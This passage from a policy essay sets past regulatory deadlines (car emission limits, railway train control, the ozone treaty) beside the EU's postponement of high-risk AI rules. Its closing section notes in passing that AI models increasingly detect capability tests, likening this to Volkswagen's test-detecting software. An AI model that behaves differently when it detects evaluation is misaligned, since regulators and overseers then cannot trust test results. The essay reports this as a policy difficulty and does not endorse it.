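Ruckelshaus expected the California limits to require a *catalytic converter*, a device in the exhaust pipe that turns pollutants into less harmful gases. He feared that if carmakers fitted converters to every model at once, shortages and faulty parts could stop production. Starting with California, which bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, would give every manufacturer experience before the full limits applied. Ford and General Motors had proposed special limits for California.

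### The converter arrived before the limits did

The full limits didn't take effect in 1976 because Congress postponed them in 1974, during the oil crisis, and the EPA delayed them another year in 1975. Congress delayed them again in August 1977, shortly before the 1978 models went on sale. The next table uses Chen and colleagues' record of the federal limits.

| Pollutant | Original limit, in grams per mile | First due | Applied from | Delay |
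|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 models | 1980 models | 5 years |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 models | 1981 models, with exceptions | 6 years |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 models | 1994 models | 18 years |

The exceptions were large. The EPA let about a third of the petrol cars from 1981 and 1982 emit up to 7 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. Congress replaced the original limit on nitrogen oxides with a looser one of 1.0 gram per mile, which applied from 1981, and restored the stricter limit only in 1990.

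The law failed to hold to its dates, but the technology spread much faster than that failure suggests. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) shows that no 1974 models had a catalytic converter, while about 81% of 1975 models had one that treated hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. By 1981, 69% of new cars had fuel injection, a newer converter that also treated nitrogen oxides, or both.

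The 1975 figure is surprising because Ruckelshaus thought most models outside California could meet the temporary limits without a converter. Carmakers probably had two reasons for fitting converters anyway. Earlier controls had adjusted the engine, which made cars burn more fuel and run less smoothly, while a converter cleaned the exhaust after it left the engine. Carmakers also still expected the full limits to apply within a year or two, and had already spent money developing converters.

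Catalytic converters needed unleaded petrol because lead damages the catalyst. The EPA required fuel companies to make it generally available by 1 July 1974, a few months before the first cars that needed it. Unlike the EU's standards for high-risk AI, the fuel requirement had its own binding deadline, which fell before the main duty began.

Starting in 1975, the temporary limits halved the permitted emissions of hydrocarbons and nearly halved those of carbon monoxide, so the public got part of the benefit while the industry got more time. When EU legislators postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, they didn't require a lighter version in the meantime.

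Compliance cost less than the industry had predicted. Chen and colleagues report estimates of $875 to $1,350 per car in 1981, in 2002 prices. Carmakers tended to overestimate the cost, generally by more than regulators underestimated it.

### Why an industry might choose to fail

Carmakers knew more about their own engines than the EPA did. *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) uses game theory to study how an industry uses this advantage. In the model, the regulator can't commit to a standard in advance and doesn't know how well the industry can innovate. *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) summarises Yao's result that an industry will spend too little on research if its firms decide the amount jointly.

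A simplified example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose the industry has missed a deadline. It may be incapable of meeting the standard, or it may have held back on purpose. If it held back, enforcing the standard brings society a net gain of 20, because the companies can still catch up at some cost. If it is incapable, enforcement shuts factories and costs society 100. Let q be the probability that it is incapable. The regulator should enforce only if

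20(1 − q) > 100q,

which means q has to be below 1/6, or about 17%. If the regulator starts out less sure of the industry than that, a capable industry can do nothing and expect relief.

Greater confidence that the industry can comply doesn't fully solve the regulator's problem. Suppose the regulator initially sees only a 10% chance that the industry can't comply. If every capable industry complied, a failure would prove that the industry was incapable, and the regulator would relent. But then a capable industry could win relief by failing on purpose. In equilibrium, a capable industry does so about 56% of the time, which is just often enough for a failure to raise the regulator's estimate from 10% to 17%, where it is undecided between enforcing the deadline and relenting.

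The model explains why so much of the court case concerned the burden of proof. Companies had to show that the technology was unavailable, but the court also required the EPA to show that its predictions were reliable. The requirement on the EPA protected honest companies from a bad forecast, but it also made it harder for the agency to challenge a company that hadn't tried to comply.

Chrysler spent only 10% to 16% as much on emissions research as General Motors or Ford did, and some people thought it was stalling. But Chrysler was smaller and had less money to invest, so its low spending doesn't prove that it was.

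The settlement of the 1969 conspiracy case complicated the EPA's task by barring carmakers from sharing research on emissions. Vinsel, in *Establishing the State of the Art*, describes this as creating an information vacuum, which the EPA's hearings and subpoenas helped to fill. Still, the ban should have made it harder for carmakers to hold back together, as they do in Yao's model.

In Puller's own model, competition can give a company a reason to innovate even though the regulator might respond by tightening the rule. A company that can meet a strict standard more cheaply than its rivals may want the standard to be strict. In some cases, a regulator that remains free to change the standard gets more innovation than one that has committed to it. Companies are therefore most likely to hold back on innovation when they act as a group or have similar costs.

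### Car pollution and airbags

Carmakers still developed converters, even if they expected relief and often got it. Gerard and Lave (2005), in *Implementing technology-forcing policies*, attribute much of this success to credible enforcement. The law allowed a fine of up to $10,000 for each car sold in violation, and after the one-year suspension, the companies had to go back to Congress for more time.

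In 1970 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to provide automatic crash protection, in practice airbags, for front seats by July 1973 and all seats by July 1974. Airbags didn't become compulsory for nearly 20 years. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) argues that politics and the regulatory process explain the contrast with the pollution limits, rather than differences in cost or complexity. The road safety agency could postpone its own rule, so carmakers only had to persuade the agency, while the pollution limits were in a statute.

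Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, think this explanation treats the technology as a "black box". Carmakers had introduced early versions of both devices by 1975, but a first version is a poor guide to how hard a system will be to perfect, especially when carmakers and their suppliers have to develop it together. The criticism is fair, since two cases aren't enough to separate the effects of the law from those of the engineering. It weakens Gerard and Lave's claim but gives little reason to reject it.

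Other research supports the importance of enforcement. ITIF's *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018) reviewed the literature and found 12 conditions that make innovation more likely, including that companies find the threat of enforcement credible and that higher authorities are unlikely to make the regulator relax the rule. But no single condition guaranteed success. California had to scale back its 1990 requirement for zero-emission cars because carmakers couldn't produce them at a reasonable cost.

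### Train control: more time for those who had made progress

*Positive train control* uses equipment on the track and in the locomotive to stop a train before certain accidents. According to the Federal Railroad Administration (2020), it is designed to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, and trains entering work zones or taking a track switch set the wrong way. Locomotives from different companies have to work with the system on any line they share.

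President George W. Bush signed the law requiring positive train control on 16 October 2008, five weeks after a commuter train and a freight train collided in Los Angeles, killing 25 people. Railways had until 31 December 2015 to install it. Legislators had been working on a rail safety bill before the crash, but they finished it so quickly afterward that the deadline seems to have owed more to public pressure than to any estimate of how long the work would take.

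The work was hard because railways had to develop much of the equipment, obtain radio frequencies and make nearly 100 operators' systems compatible. Another regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, also delayed them in 2013 when it stopped them from putting up thousands of antenna poles while it decided how to review the effect on historic and tribal sites.

By 2015 most railways were far from ready. Several large ones warned that they would stop carrying passengers and some dangerous chemicals rather than break the law. Congress gave in that October, two months before the deadline, and postponed it to the end of 2018.

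So far this resembles the EU's postponement of its high-risk rules, but Congress attached conditions to any further delay. A railway could have up to two more years only if, by the end of 2018, it had installed all the equipment, acquired the radio frequencies and trained its staff as the law required. It also had to show progress in testing. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, Amtrak and the largest freight railways had to be running the system, or an approved demonstration of it, on most of their territories or route miles. Smaller railways needed a demonstration on at least one territory, or had to meet other criteria set by the regulator. Each railway also had to submit a schedule and certify in writing that it would finish on time.

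In Kleit's model, the prospect of relief encourages a company to miss the standard by a wide margin. These milestones reversed that incentive for railways, because Congress gave relief only to those that had nearly finished. A railway that had done nothing would face penalties in January 2019, while better-prepared railways got two more years. Unprepared railways could no longer count on a postponement for the whole group unless Congress changed the law again.

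The table shows how much of the required track had a working system.

| Date | Freight railways | Passenger railways |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2016 | 16% | 24% |
| End of 2017 | 56% | 24% |
| 30 September 2020 | 99.6% of all required track | (included) |
| 29 December 2020 | 100% of all required track | (included) |

Only four railways reported that they had finished by the 2018 deadline. The others qualified for more time, including passenger railways that had made almost no visible progress in 2017. The milestones probably pushed them to act, and the regulator probably also applied its criteria for smaller railways generously. In autumn 2020, the Federal Railroad Administration counted about 223 miles still to activate, and the railways finished them two days before the extended deadline.

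The final figure was 57,536 miles across 41 railways. The federal government helped by providing about $3.4 billion in grants and loans. Because all the railways got the same offer of an extension, nobody can say how many would have finished by 2020 without the milestones.

In December 2017 a passenger train derailed near DuPont, Washington, after taking a curve far too fast, and three people died. The line didn't yet have working train control, which should have been running two years earlier under the original deadline. Accident investigators concluded that the system would have prevented the derailment.

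### The ozone layer: dates that moved forward

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases could rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had confirmed what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs in 1989, then cut it by 20% in 1993 and by half in 1998. These figures were a compromise between governments that wanted deep cuts and others that wanted little more than a freeze, so the original dates were partly political.

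But the negotiators expected to revise them. The treaty sets out a procedure with four steps:

1. At least every four years, starting in 1990, panels of experts review the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its cost.
2. A government that wants a different date proposes it at least six months before a meeting.
3. The governments try to agree. If they can't, they may vote. Under the 1987 text, a change needed a two-thirds majority that also represented at least half of the members' total consumption.
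4. The change binds every member six months after it receives official notice, including those that voted against it.

No parliament has to ratify such an adjustment, so it is much faster than a new treaty, but it applies only to chemicals that the existing treaty covers. To add a new chemical, governments have to adopt an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

They used both routes in London in 1990 and in Copenhagen in 1992. The table gives the dates for industrial countries.

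| Chemicals | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main CFCs | Half by 1998 | End by 2000 | End by 1996 |
| Halons, used in fire extinguishers | Freeze in 1992 | End by 2000 | End by 1994 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | Not covered | End by 2000 | End by 1996 |
| Methyl chloroform, a cleaning solvent | Not covered | End by 2005 | End by 1996 |

New evidence about the danger drove both changes. In August and September 1987, research aircraft flew into the Antarctic ozone hole and found high levels of a chlorine compound exactly where ozone was low. This largely settled the cause of the hole before the London meeting. By 1991 scientists had also measured summer and winter ozone losses over the middle latitudes, where most people in industrial countries live.

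Technology experts also found that industry could replace the chemicals sooner than negotiators had assumed. Electronics companies, for example, learned to clean circuit boards with water or to do without cleaning. After the United States banned most CFC spray cans in the 1970s, companies developed other propellants and pumps that, according to Lee and colleagues, cost less than the CFC propellants they replaced.

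Some producers had their own reasons to support an earlier date. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, planned to stop producing them ahead of schedule. Puller reports that some analysts thought DuPont hoped to speed up regulation and hurt rivals that had no alternatives to CFCs. This is the opposite of the behaviour in Yao's model, and it is more likely when one company is well ahead of the others.

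Bringing a deadline forward also makes planning harder, and a company that had scheduled its work for 2000 had reason to complain in 1992. But companies have reason to prepare early if a deadline might be brought forward, and to wait if it might be postponed.

#### Exemptions for essential uses

An earlier date was easier to accept because governments could exempt particular uses. Under the rules they adopted in 1992, a use counts as essential only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and no acceptable alternative is technically and economically feasible. A government requesting an exemption must also show that users have taken all economically feasible steps to reduce the amount they need, and that recycled or stored supplies won't be enough.

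A government nominates a use, the technology panel reviews the request, and all the members decide how much to allow and for which years. For 1994 they allowed no new halon for industrial countries, because existing stocks and substitutes were enough. They did exempt CFCs for asthma inhalers, because patients needed them and companies had to test replacements for safety. Those exemptions lasted well over a decade in some countries, but governments had to keep justifying them.

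The main date could therefore hold even though some users weren't ready. EU legislators, by contrast, postponed the high-risk AI duties even for companies that could have complied. Exempting selected uses would have been more precise, but someone would have had to judge thousands of products, far more than the number of requests the ozone panels had to consider.

#### How well the dates held

Most industrial countries ended ordinary CFC production by 1996. Russia and several of its neighbours did not, and Russia closed its last CFC plants only in 2000, with foreign money. Developing countries had more time from the start. Their deadline for ending CFC use was 2010, and they received help from a fund that governments created in 1990.

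Researchers could check compliance by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one major CFC had been rising since about 2012, although countries reported almost no production. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities acted. The violation was serious, but researchers could detect it from outside the country responsible. Scientists writing for the treaty's members in 2022 expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

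### What AI regulators would have to do without

Regulators in these cases could measure what they wanted to control. An inspector can collect exhaust and weigh the pollutants, and monitoring stations can detect a few CFC molecules among a trillion others. AI regulators have nothing comparable, because tests of what a model can do are imprecise and models increasingly detect them. Volkswagen's diesel software also detected official tests, and it reduced emissions while they lasted. Researchers helped to expose the cheating by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, but nobody has an equally simple way to measure the risk from an AI model in everyday use.

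Exhaust measurements didn't settle everything, either. In 1972 the EPA and the carmakers had data from the same cars but disagreed about how the equipment would age. Measurements are best for showing what has already happened, so a decision about a future date always needs a forecast as well.

The technical target also stayed the same. The hydrocarbon limit that applied in 1980 was the one Congress had called for ten years earlier, so engineers' work towards it during that decade was still useful. A CFC molecule does the same damage in any year. AI developers, by contrast, replace their leading models within months, so a test or a computing threshold can become outdated before the duty that depends on it begins. A five-year delay to an exhaust limit postponed a benefit that people still wanted, but an AI rule delayed that long might cover systems that few people still use.

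Finally, in all three cases engineers could identify a replacement. Carmakers had test cars with converters by 1972, and chemical companies had candidates to replace CFCs by the late 1980s. Railways knew what train control had to do, though building it was difficult. For the more advanced AI risks, nobody yet knows which safeguards would be enough, so a panel of experts would struggle to report that a substitute was available.

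These differences are smaller for some AI duties than for others. A label on an AI-generated image is fairly easy to check, and its purpose doesn't change with each new model. High-risk AI could also have milestones like the railways', even without a way to measure risk, because they track work that a regulator can check, such as keeping logs. EU legislators could have required such steps from any company that wanted the extra 16 months, but they gave the time to every company.
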